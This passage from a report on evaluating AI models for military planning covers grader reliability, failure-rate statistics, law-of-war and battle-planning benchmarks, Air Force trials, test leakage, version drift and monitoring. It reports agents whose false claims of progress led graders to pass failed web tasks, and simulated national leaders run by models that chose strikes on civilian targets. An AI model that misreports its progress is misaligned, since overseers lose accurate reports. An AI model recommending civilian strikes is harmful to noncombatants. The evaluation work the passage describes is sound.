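The best graders matched people or came close. One model grader wrongly passed an agent that rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed its confidential instructions in the refusal. The criterion was that the agent shouldn't disclose those instructions. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6 percent of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, which makes their test easier than much real grading.

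Graders do much worse when they have to find the errors themselves. For *TRAIL* (2025), experts marked 841 errors in 148 records of agents at work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored 18 percent on one set of tasks and 5 percent on another for identifying both the type and location of errors. Three models couldn't process the longest records. Models have improved since then, which explains part of the gap between these scores and the 2026 ones. But a tester reviewing a campaign plan often doesn't know which criterion matters, which makes the work closer to the *TRAIL* task.

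The wording of the rubric also affects verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked graders to label up to 500 agent records as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite meant the same thing. They also ran identical prompts three times to measure ordinary noise. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the noise, the largest effect among the five graders. The graders did respond sensibly when the policy was made more lenient, changing 32 to 71 percent of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

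Rewording caused no extra changes in the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model tested. But pairs of identical runs disagreed 6.3 percent of the time, even at temperature zero. A stronger grader may solve the wording problem and still not give repeatable verdicts.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more worrying result from 1,000 medical conversations. Researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion and left the answer unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8 percent of verdicts flipped for answers from Gemma and 32.2 percent for answers from Llama, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and errors missed in a manual check could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

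### What the grader sees

A grader shown only the final answer may appear to detect faults that don't change that answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, giving 400 records with exact labels. A 14-billion-parameter model, shown only the request and the final reply, flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faults of four types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the correct runs just as often, because the text it was shown was identical, so it hadn't detected any of these faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs.

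Testers should therefore report both a grader's catch rate (the share of failures that it flags) and its false-flag rate (the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags). A grader that flags 76 percent of failures is useless if it also flags 76 percent of good outputs.

Showing the grader more of the record can also mislead it, because the record includes the agent's own account of what it did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes tests on 800 records of agents doing web tasks. Researchers rewrote the agents' explanations but left their actions and the screens unchanged. With GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V as graders, false claims of progress raised the share of failed tasks marked as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, two agents succeeded about equally often, but the graders overstated the success rate of the more confidently worded one by about 20 to 23 points.

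Warning GPT-4o not to trust the explanations cut the increase from 27 points to 18. Without the explanations, graders missed more of the real successes, by up to 13 points. The tests used 2025 models on web tasks, and newer graders may be harder to mislead. Ordinary software can check some of a planning agent's claims without a grader. If the agent writes that it confirmed a convoy with the logistics cell, a program can search the message log for the confirmation.

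*BabelJudge* (2026) lists further errors graders make when comparing agent records, such as preferring the longer record or overlooking a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Testers can measure how often a grader makes these errors by damaging a correct record in known ways, as Mohammadi did.

A grader's findings help only if someone acts on them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent. In 100 conversations, the automated pass/fail check found no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The grader had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, but its rubric had no category for them, and it filed 113 under "brand voice". The pass/fail check also didn't use the rubric scores. A military rubric that covers accuracy and style,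 but not whether the agent acted without approval, could hide a serious failure in the same way.

### One real failure in six flags

Like the alarms about nuclear cargoes, most of a grader's flags are false when failures are rare. Suppose an assistant fails on 0.5 percent of requests, and a grader catches 80 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good outputs. For 100,000 outputs:

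| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 500 | 400 |
| Good outputs | 99,500 | 1,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,390 |

The grader reports a failure rate of 2.4 percent, almost five times the true one, and only one flag in six is real. If testers know how often the grader errs, they can correct the figure:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

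Here that gives (2.39 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 0.5 percent. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for machine graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the grader's error rates and the test results.

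The correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. With the same 2,390 flags and the same catch rate, it gives:

| False-flag rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.88% |
| 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 2.3% | 0.12% |
| 2.5% | Below zero, which is impossible |

If the grader flags 2.3 percent of good outputs instead of 2 percent, the assistant fails about a quarter as often as the testers believed. If it flags 1.7 percent, the assistant fails almost twice as often as they believed. The catch rate matters much less, since lowering it from 80 to 70 percent only moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.57 percent. The formula is also much more reliable when failures are common. If the assistant failed on 30 percent of requests, using 2.3 instead of 2 percent would lower the estimate only to 29.7 percent.

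Zhang and colleagues explain that when a check flags no failures, as with their ordering agent, no correction can recover the true failure rate.

### How many labelled cases a grader needs

If a grader wrongly flags 2 percent of good outputs, testers need about 8,400 outputs that experts have confirmed as good to measure that rate to within 0.3 points with 95 percent confidence. Peng and colleagues' annotators took about 500 hours to review 2,458 items, or about 12 minutes each. At that pace, 8,400 outputs would take about 1,700 hours, and the corrected failure rate would still be uncertain by nearly 0.4 points either way. Experts could get the same precision without the grader by marking about 1,300 random outputs.

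Machine grading can save labour when failures are common. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader recognises 90 percent of right answers and 70 percent of wrong ones, and marks 30 percent of all answers as right. About 200 labelled cases are then enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. That precision is useful for comparing early prototypes but much too coarse for a system that should fail no more than once in 1,000 requests.

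Testers may also have to repeat the labelling for each model they assess. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still holds when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates don't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that those rates can change a great deal from one model to another. For one grader marking biology answers, the gap between the catch rate and the false-flag rate, which is 0.78 in the example above, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Testers who use one set of error rates for both models can end up ranking them in the wrong order with high confidence, even after the correction. A buyer choosing between two suppliers' planning assistants would therefore need expert-labelled cases from each.

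When failures are rare, a grader's score alone can't provide the trustworthy failure rate that certification needs. Graders can still help testers search for failures, because the search only needs to turn up real examples, and an expert can dismiss a false flag in a few minutes. They are also useful for checking that known failures haven't returned after an update. Zhang and colleagues argue that automated grading should be a minimum check of this kind, not a replacement for human review.

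Testers can get a sounder estimate by using the grader to decide which outputs experts check. In the example, experts would check all 2,390 flagged outputs and find the 400 real failures. They would also check a random 3,000 of the unflagged outputs and should find about three more failures, which suggests about 100 in the whole unflagged group. The two checks give an estimated failure rate of 0.5 percent, accurate to roughly 0.12 percentage points, from 5,390 expert verdicts. Without the grader, the same precision would take about 13,600 verdicts. Testers don't need to know the grader's error rates, because experts check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

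The experts also make mistakes, and the same arithmetic applies to them. The two groups who labelled Peng and colleagues' items disagreed on almost 10 percent of them before settling their differences. If experts wrongly failed one good output in 100, they would report a failure rate of about 1.5 percent for an assistant whose true rate is 0.5 percent. At least two experts should therefore agree on each failure before it is counted.

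## What have tests on military tasks measured so far?

Armed forces rarely publish their tests of general-purpose models, so most public evidence comes from university researchers and US Air Force press releases. Researchers have tested models on the law of war, asked them to plan battles from written scenarios and had them run countries in simulated crises. The Air Force has compared AI planning tools with its own staff. Nobody ran these tests to certify a particular system, but some models appear in more than one test, so a few comparisons are possible.

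### Questions about the rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, a US Marine Corps teaching text on rules of engagement, and the US Joint Ethics Regulation. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families drafted the questions from individual passages, and people checked each answer against the passage. One question concerns a valuable target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and only with feasible precautions.

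The results table lists 20 models, although the text says 21. Mistral 7B had the lowest accuracy, 81.1 percent, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the highest, 95.4 percent. With three options, a model that knows nothing still gets about a third right. If a model either knows a rule or guesses at random, then

share of rules known = (accuracy − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

This gives 72 percent for Mistral 7B and 93 percent for the two top-scoring models. The true figures may be lower, because the models may not guess at random. In two of the three sample questions in the paper, the right option is the longest and most carefully qualified, so a model could pick it by its style.

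Written rules are finite, so testers could report what share of each document's clauses their questions cover. Johns and colleagues give the number of questions in each of their twelve categories (about 43 on average) but not the number of clauses they left out. Some questions also have little to do with fighting, such as a sample question about a senior officer's financial disclosure form.

The commercial models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small versions. GPT-4o missed only about 24 questions, and a few of those may be faulty, so the test probably can't distinguish between today's stronger models. Johns and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that a model is competent at structured judgements, not that it is ready for autonomous use.

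### Battles on paper

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which the model plays a tactical commander and drafts a course of action. Its 136 scenarios are based on real battles and conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and weapons removed. Each took three to five hours to verify and annotate. The model earns up to ten points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting its own troops, which Li and colleagues rescale to a score between 0 and 1. They measure legal compliance separately, as the share of legally constrained decisions in which the model's recommendation respected the constraint.

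| Models | Legal compliance | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 85–92% | 8–18% |
| Large open (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick) | 76–82% | 3–5% |
| Small open (Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama-3.2-3B) | 31–39% | 1–2% |

Small models matter because a vehicle or a forward post may have no link to a data centre. Engineers often compress them further by storing their parameters with less precision. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cut its legal compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent, so tests have to use the compressed version that units will receive.

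Three of the nine models under test (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) also marked the answers, using checklists that military lawyers had written. Li and colleagues compared these judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, and each judge disagreed with the experts on between two and four (7 to 15 percent). That is about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 broke the law by the judges' count (8 percent). A majority vote of the three judges will remove some errors, but not the ones they share. Even with perfect marking, 136 scenarios with one legal decision each would put Claude's true compliance anywhere between about 86 and 95 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5 percent is well inside that range, so the test doesn't reliably show which of the top two complies more often. The large gap between the commercial models and the small ones is much more reliable.

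Li and colleagues also tested the models on incomplete and contradictory intelligence. When they deleted 40 percent of the sentences in each scenario, Claude's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74. At 60 percent it fell to 0.52. Replacing 40 percent of the tactical data with contradictory reports had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction.

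This result matters for a headquarters assistant because conflicting reports are common in war. But Li and colleagues did not test officers on the same damaged scenarios. Removing 60 percent of the text also removes facts that earn points on the checklist, so a good officer might score 0.52 too. The behaviour is stronger evidence than the lower score, because a competent officer would at least report that the sources disagree.

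Li and colleagues report running the tests in January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so it is unclear which version they tested.

The 136 scenarios cover a small part of what a command system might face. Li and colleagues sort them by four kinds of terrain, four kinds of conflict and three force ratios, which makes 48 combinations. Only 12 scenarios involve "hybrid" conflict, where the models did worst. Even if spread evenly, they would cover each combination of terrain and force ratio only once. Only 19 scenarios are wars between states. The mix follows the history of conflicts since 1945 rather than the operational profile of any particular staff.

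### A crisis run from a menu

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, looked at choices over time instead of a single plan. In each simulation, six invented nations, all run by the same model, responded to one another over 14 turns. On each turn, a nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets, and five on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations that serve both military and civilian purposes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

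| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |

These counts look less alarming as a share of all choices. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4 percent of the maximum. If the nations had picked from the list at random, they would have hit about 42 civilian targets per simulation, so all three models avoided these targets most of the time. A commander would still reject an adviser that suggested bombing a hospital 1 percent of the time.

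Drinkall also gave every civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three historical incidents, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This suggests a short test could miss behaviour that appears only late in a long crisis.

The menu probably affected the results, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half of the options were strikes. A real planning tool wouldn't list "refugee camp" next to "naval vessel". A strike in the simulation also has no consequences beyond a line in the next turn's summary. The study had no human players, so it can rank the models but can't show whether they are worse than people. Drinkall presents the study as an illustration of the risks and doesn't claim to predict how a military version would behave.

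### Trials with Air Force planners

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025, called DASH, in which software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force says that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In the second, staff working by hand produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a 400-fold difference in speed according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that doesn't suit the weather. He expected people to have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, and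 blamed the two-week schedule for some of the faults.

The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the human teams. In one case, 70 percent of recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. Both accounts could be true, since the human plans may have had errors too.

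Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. At the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, 6,000 such solutions provide about as much evidence as 66 independent trials. An officer who spent two minutes on each would need 200 hours to check them all, and at 70 percent validity about 1,800 would be invalid.

The third experiment produced the most favourable figures. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release by Henley, reports that seven teams built tools for American, Canadian and British operators. The best tool reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity", while 48 percent of people's plans were viable. The tools took under a minute and people took about 19.

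There are several reasons to treat the gap between 97 and 48 percent with caution:

- The 97 percent belongs to the best of the tools, and the release doesn't give the others' scores or the number of plans judged. If all seven tools had really been 90 percent viable and the Air Force had judged 30 plans from each, there would have been about a three in four chance that at least one scored 97 percent or more.
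- According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the scenario was not one that Air Force training typically covers. The planners might have done better on familiar work.
- The simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Weather was behind the kind of error that Claude had described after the second experiment, so the third is weak evidence that the developers had fixed it.

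One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. Her comment and the 97 percent figure may both be fair, because a workable plan can still need improving.

Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said his team saw no hallucinations. He didn't say how many outputs the team had checked, and even finding none in a hundred independent outputs would be consistent with a rate of up to 3 percent. The release doesn't identify which tools contained a language model, so it isn't clear how much, if at all, these results apply to general-purpose models.

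The Air Force held at least two more trials in 2026. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes one in May that combined tools from the three DASH events and included Space Force staff, with four allied nations observing. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes the other, which a Space Force officer's crew joined in July. Officials there discussed workload and how quickly they could buy and adapt such tools. Neither trial appears to have produced a public viability figure like those of 2025.

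### One model, two verdicts

| Test | Task | Size | How it was scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | Answer questions about rules | 519 questions | Answer key | 81–95% correct |
| Li and colleagues | Draft a battle plan | 136 scenarios | Three AI judges with expert checklists | 31–92% legal compliance |
| Drinkall | Choose actions in a crisis | 90 simulations | Count of strikes by type | Civilian targets hit in 17–67% of simulations |
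| Third DASH experiment | Propose courses of action for staff | Not published | Air Force evaluation | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

GPT-4o was in both the first and third tests. It answered 95.4 percent of the questions about rules correctly but struck a civilian target in about a third of its simulated crises. Gemini 2.5 scored 94.1 percent on the questions and struck a civilian target in about a sixth of its crises, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model. A buyer who looked only at the question scores would have seen that both models could usually answer questions about the law correctly, but not that they struck civilian targets in simulations.

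Models may know a rule but fail to apply it when nobody asks about it. Li and colleagues found some support for this. The models that mentioned the relevant legal constraint most often also complied most often, which suggests that many violations come from not noticing the constraint. Five models complied 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points more often when they reasoned step by step before answering. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have treated Drinkall's simulation as a game in which any option it was offered was allowed. Testers could check this by asking the model after each simulation whether its strikes were lawful.

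Across the studies, results depended heavily on the choice of model. In Drinkall's simulations, the model affected civilian targeting more than the region of the crisis did. Refusal rates differed between studies. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions in the multiple-choice test, while GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the battle scenarios. Johns and colleagues had removed violent wording from their multiple-choice questions to prevent refusals, so the battle scenarios are probably a better guide to how often an unmodified commercial model would refuse a staff officer's requests. A version built for the military might refuse less often.

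The most useful feature of the Air Force's trials is their comparison with people, which the academic studies lack. But those studies describe their methods and give results for every model, so readers can find the weak points. An Air Force trial with published methods would have both advantages.

### How test questions leak

Developers collect training text from the public internet, so a test that researchers post online can end up in the next model's training data. A model that has seen the questions and answers may repeat them without being able to do the task. If it gets every leaked question right, then

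measured score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true score

A model that can do 70 percent of the tasks will score 76 percent if a fifth of the questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly. Leaks can happen even if no one copies the test, because someone may post a discussion of the answers or a developer may train a model on very similar exercises to raise its score.

Li and colleagues looked for leaks by giving models the start of a scenario and checking whether they completed it from the historical record. They also used a stricter method on the open models only, because it needs a model's internal probabilities. They discarded any scenario that failed either check. Their results suggest that anonymising the rest didn't fully work. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, even though the names had been removed, while no model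 refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. The models probably recognised the conflict from its details. If so, they may also have known how other battles in the set turned out.

Running the test can also expose its scenarios. Li and colleagues accessed the large models through the developers' cloud services, so the scenarios passed through computers the team didn't control. A contract can forbid a developer to keep the scenarios or train on them, but testers usually have to trust the developer to comply.

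Testers can protect a test by keeping it secret, which is why the Pentagon's AI manual requires an independent dataset. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a platform for this in July 2026. Organisations can submit a task and a dataset nobody else has access to, and developers can submit models for testing on it (NIST, 2026). NIST runs every model on the same data with the same measures and publishes the scores with their uncertainty, but keeps the data hidden. Participation is voluntary.

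The platform is very new and opened with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, none of them military. NIST plans to grow to hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. An armed force could contribute a logistics task to such a platform, but it would need a separate platform for classified intelligence.

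Outsiders can't check hidden questions for faults. Readers can spot the clue in the length of the multiple-choice answers only because Johns and colleagues printed some examples. Testers could publish a small sample and keep the rest secret. They could also generate new questions for each test so that no fixed list can leak, as *HalluLens* (2025) does to measure how often models make false statements. That benchmark covers general knowledge, though, so a good result would be weak evidence that a model won't invent a grid reference.

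### Uses without a public test

None of these tests put a general-purpose model in direct control of a weapon, though classified programmes may have run some that did.

The tests are barely better at covering uses that already exist. Claude reportedly ranked targets in the campaign against Iran, but no published test has had a model rank real targets from live intelligence and then checked what the targets turned out to be. No test has planted false documents among the sources, as an enemy might. Li and colleagues came closest by using contradictory reports, but they replaced facts at random rather than to mislead, as an enemy would.

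The trials also leave out how many bad plans the officers caught, which is the most important figure for a decision aid. Henley reports that the officers' trust in the tools grew during the third experiment. That is good if the tools deserved it, but it could also mean that the officers checked less carefully. The Air Force could find out by including a few plans with known faults in each batch and counting how many its officers approve.

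## How long does a test result stay valid?

Evidence currency is whether a past test result still holds for the system now in service. Developers have released successors to every model in Drinkall's 2025 crisis simulations, and anyone who applies those results to the newer models has to assume that they behave like the ones tested.

Testers of conventional systems have less reason to worry about results going out of date. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that these systems can pass through component, integration and operational tests in order, without necessarily returning to earlier stages. Systems based on machine learning can change between development and fielding, so testers have to keep testing them after deployment. The Department of Defense guidebook adds that rapid configuration changes make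 it harder to generalise from any single test.

### What ends a result's validity

Armed forces keep evidence current mainly through configuration control. They record the exact version of every part, and a declared change to any of them prompts a decision about retesting. For an AI assistant in a headquarters, this catches only some of the changes that matter:

| Change | Does configuration control catch it? |
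|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, unless the developer alters something behind the same version name |
| Reworded prompt template (the standing instructions around each request) | Yes, if the template is under version control |
| New tools or documents | Usually for a tool, often not for a document added to an existing library |
| Stored memory | No |
| New mission | No, because the software is the same |

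A new mission changes the mix of requests, which in the invented headquarters example raised the failure rate eightfold. Changes in stored memory are harder to spot. The ship-tracking agent that Richard and colleagues describe carries its picture of the sea from one shift to the next, so the relieving officer doesn't have to start again. It passes on sensor reports and its own inferences from them without marking which is which.

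Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent infers from a ship's slow, looping course that the ship is fishing, and stores that conclusion. At 8 a.m. the new officer sees the ship labeled as a fishing boat. The agent may also stop checking the ship because it already has an answer stored, whereas it would have checked in a test that began with an empty memory.

The agent's memory has changed since testing but its software has not, so the records still show the certified system and nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the memory would restore the tested state, but the officer taking over would lose the account of the situation that the agent is mainly there to provide. Engineers could have the agent store the source and time of each item, so that officers could tell a radar track from a guess. Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems rarely keep such records. Testers can also run the same requests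 with the stored memory, with altered versions of it and with none, to measure how much the memory affects the answers.

### The cost of a new version every month

Showing that a model fails less than 0.1 percent of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If a new version comes out every month and each one is retested, that is 36,000 trials a year. At ten minutes per answer, experts would spend 500 hours a month on marking, which is full-time work for three people.

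Testing also takes up part of the short time before each version is replaced. If it takes three weeks, units either run an older version while they wait or use the new one for three weeks without results. The Pentagon aims to give users new models within 30 days of release, which makes the second option more likely.

The alternative is to carry the old evidence over, which requires an argument. One that always holds is:

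failure rate of the new version ≤ failure rate of the old version + share of requests that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong

Testers who cite last month's result for an updated model, without measuring the effect of the update, are assuming that it added no errors. To show that it added errors on fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, they have to run about 3,000 requests through both versions. Experts then need to mark only the requests where the two answers differ in substance. If 5 percent differ, that is 150 answers, which take 25 hours to mark instead of 500 for the full set. But testers also need a reliable way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, which is easy for a grid reference and hard for a campaign plan.

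Each update also adds to the limit, which is 0.2 percent for the new version and would be 1.3 percent after twelve monthly updates. Each step has its own 5 percent chance of being wrong too, so testers would have to repeat the full set of trials from time to time.

### How much successive versions differ

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much behaviour changes when a user switches to a newer model and keeps everything else the same. They ran each of 900 public test items 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain.

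| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
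| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even where the average rose, between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of items got reliably worse. In the mildest case, 4.4 percent of items lost at least 20 points each. That adds about 0.9 points to a failure limit carried over from the old version, nine times the 0.1 percent the testers were trying to show. The formula doesn't count improvements, which more than made up for the losses in that case. Even so, an officer who had learned which questions the old version handles well would have to learn this again.

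These figures come from one company's models. Xu and Wu also chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, because an item that every version always gets right can't show a change. The shares would probably be lower for routine staff work. The knowledge test has only four questions on military science, far too few for any conclusion about that subject.

Part of the change is in the format of the answers. On the instruction test, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when the marking software required the exact format, but only 0.04 points below when it was lenient. An officer might not notice the difference, but a program that feeds the answer into a targeting system could reject or misread it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar problems in a small manual check of Claude models, one of which wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python.

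The same check found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the model version had not changed. The paper suggests that the developer had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. That is possible, but the model's answers also vary from run to run, so one result a day isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Testers could save a great deal of work if they could predict which answers will get worse after a model update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in an answer, across six model updates and six benchmarks, and found no single sign that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the old and new versions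 were better on harder mathematics and code.

Updates to machine graders cause the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. With one prompt, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made 2.3 percent of judgements worse. A prompt that led the grader through a rigid series of steps caused much higher rates of worsened judgements in nearly all model families. A test team that updates its grader and its assistant together can't tell which caused a change in the score.

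### Repeated runs and regression tests

A regression test repeats old tests after a change to find out whether the change broke anything. One new failure is enough to show this in conventional software, but not in a language model. Suppose a suite has 1,000 scenarios and the model passes each one 90 percent of the time. If testers run every scenario once before and once after an update that changes nothing, about 90 scenarios will still go from pass to fail.

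Testers therefore have to measure normal variation first. They run each scenario many times on the approved version, keeping the model, instructions, tools and starting memory the same, and then do the same with the new version. With 50 runs each, a fall from 45 passes to 42 could easily be chance, but a fall from 45 to 30 is very unlikely to be. Xu and Wu found that a single run would have caught only 87 of the 202 cases that had reliably got worse, and that about half of the apparent losses were in cases that had not reliably got worse.

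Testing 1,000 scenarios takes 50,000 runs per version. This is practical when software marks the answers, but not when officers do. Testers can reduce the number of runs by pooling related scenarios. *CASPER* (2026) follows earlier research in treating a group of similar cases as the right unit, because single cases are too noisy and an average over the whole suite hides too much. Twenty scenarios about damaged bridges, run five times each, give 100 results on one kind of problem.

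*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed suite of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompt template, the search method or a large part of the document library changes. The tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and ignore harmless changes in wording. But they can find only problems that resemble a case in the suite, and a change in stored memory doesn't trigger them.

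### Monitoring and the frozen copy

Monitoring software can detect changes that nobody declared. It logs the system's behavior, including the tools it calls, the sources it queries and the number of steps it takes, and flags unusual patterns. This doesn't require the correct answers. But Richard and colleagues warn that current practice mostly tracks changes in the input data, and that a baseline that updates itself can adjust to a slow decline, so the software misses it. They suggest pairing such a baseline with a fixed reference.

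One such reference is a frozen copy of the system the testers approved, with the same model, configuration and starting memory. Engineers record a sample of live inputs, replay them through the copy and compare its answers with those of the system in service.

In an invented example, engineers replay 200 requests a day. They know from repeated runs that two identical copies disagree on 6 percent of requests, so they expect about 12 disagreements a day and rarely see 20. If stored memory doubles the rate, they will see about 24 a day and should notice within a day or two. A rise from 6 to 7 percent adds only two disagreements a day, which they can't distinguish from chance. Over a month, they would see about 420 disagreements instead of 360, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

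A disagreement doesn't show which answer is better. The system in service may be right because its memory holds information the copy lacks, so an expert has to check a sample of the disagreements.

Engineers also need the old model to stay available. Commercial developers retire models on published schedules, so a frozen copy lasts only as long as the developer or a contract allows, but an armed force can keep an open-weight model indefinitely. Agents are harder to replay because the copy may query a radar that the agent in service never queried, and then there is no recorded reply to give it.

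### Staged fielding

In staged fielding, a few users get the system first, and more get it only if results stay within limits set in advance. It could work like this for a headquarters assistant:

1. The assistant receives live requests, but nobody acts on its answers.
2. One staff section uses it for work where mistakes are easy to correct, and an officer checks every answer.
3. More sections use it, and officers check a random sample.
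4. If failures exceed the limit at any stage, everyone goes back to the previous version.

This method can reveal failures that come from real users and documents, including kinds that testers didn't think of. It also limits the damage, because fewer requests mean fewer failures. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a section that sends 100 requests a day would see about three failures a month, compared with five a day across the whole headquarters.

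The method takes time and needs people to mark the answers. The supply section takes 30 days to send 3,000 requests, and by then a model on a monthly replacement schedule would already have been replaced. Success in a supply section is also weak evidence of how a model would perform in a targeting cell, where the requests are different.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A change-control plan sets out before fielding which changes the supplier may make and what evidence each one needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses such plans for medical devices that contain AI. Its rules are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first issued in final form in December 2024. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer must generally apply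 again when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With an approved plan, it can make the listed changes without a new application.

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain. A military version might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example for a headquarters assistant |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Move to the next version of the same model, or add documents to the existing library |
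| Method for developing and checking them | 3,000 fresh trials, the regression suite and two weeks alongside the frozen copy |
| Assessment of their impact | Which units a fault would affect, and how they would return to the old version |

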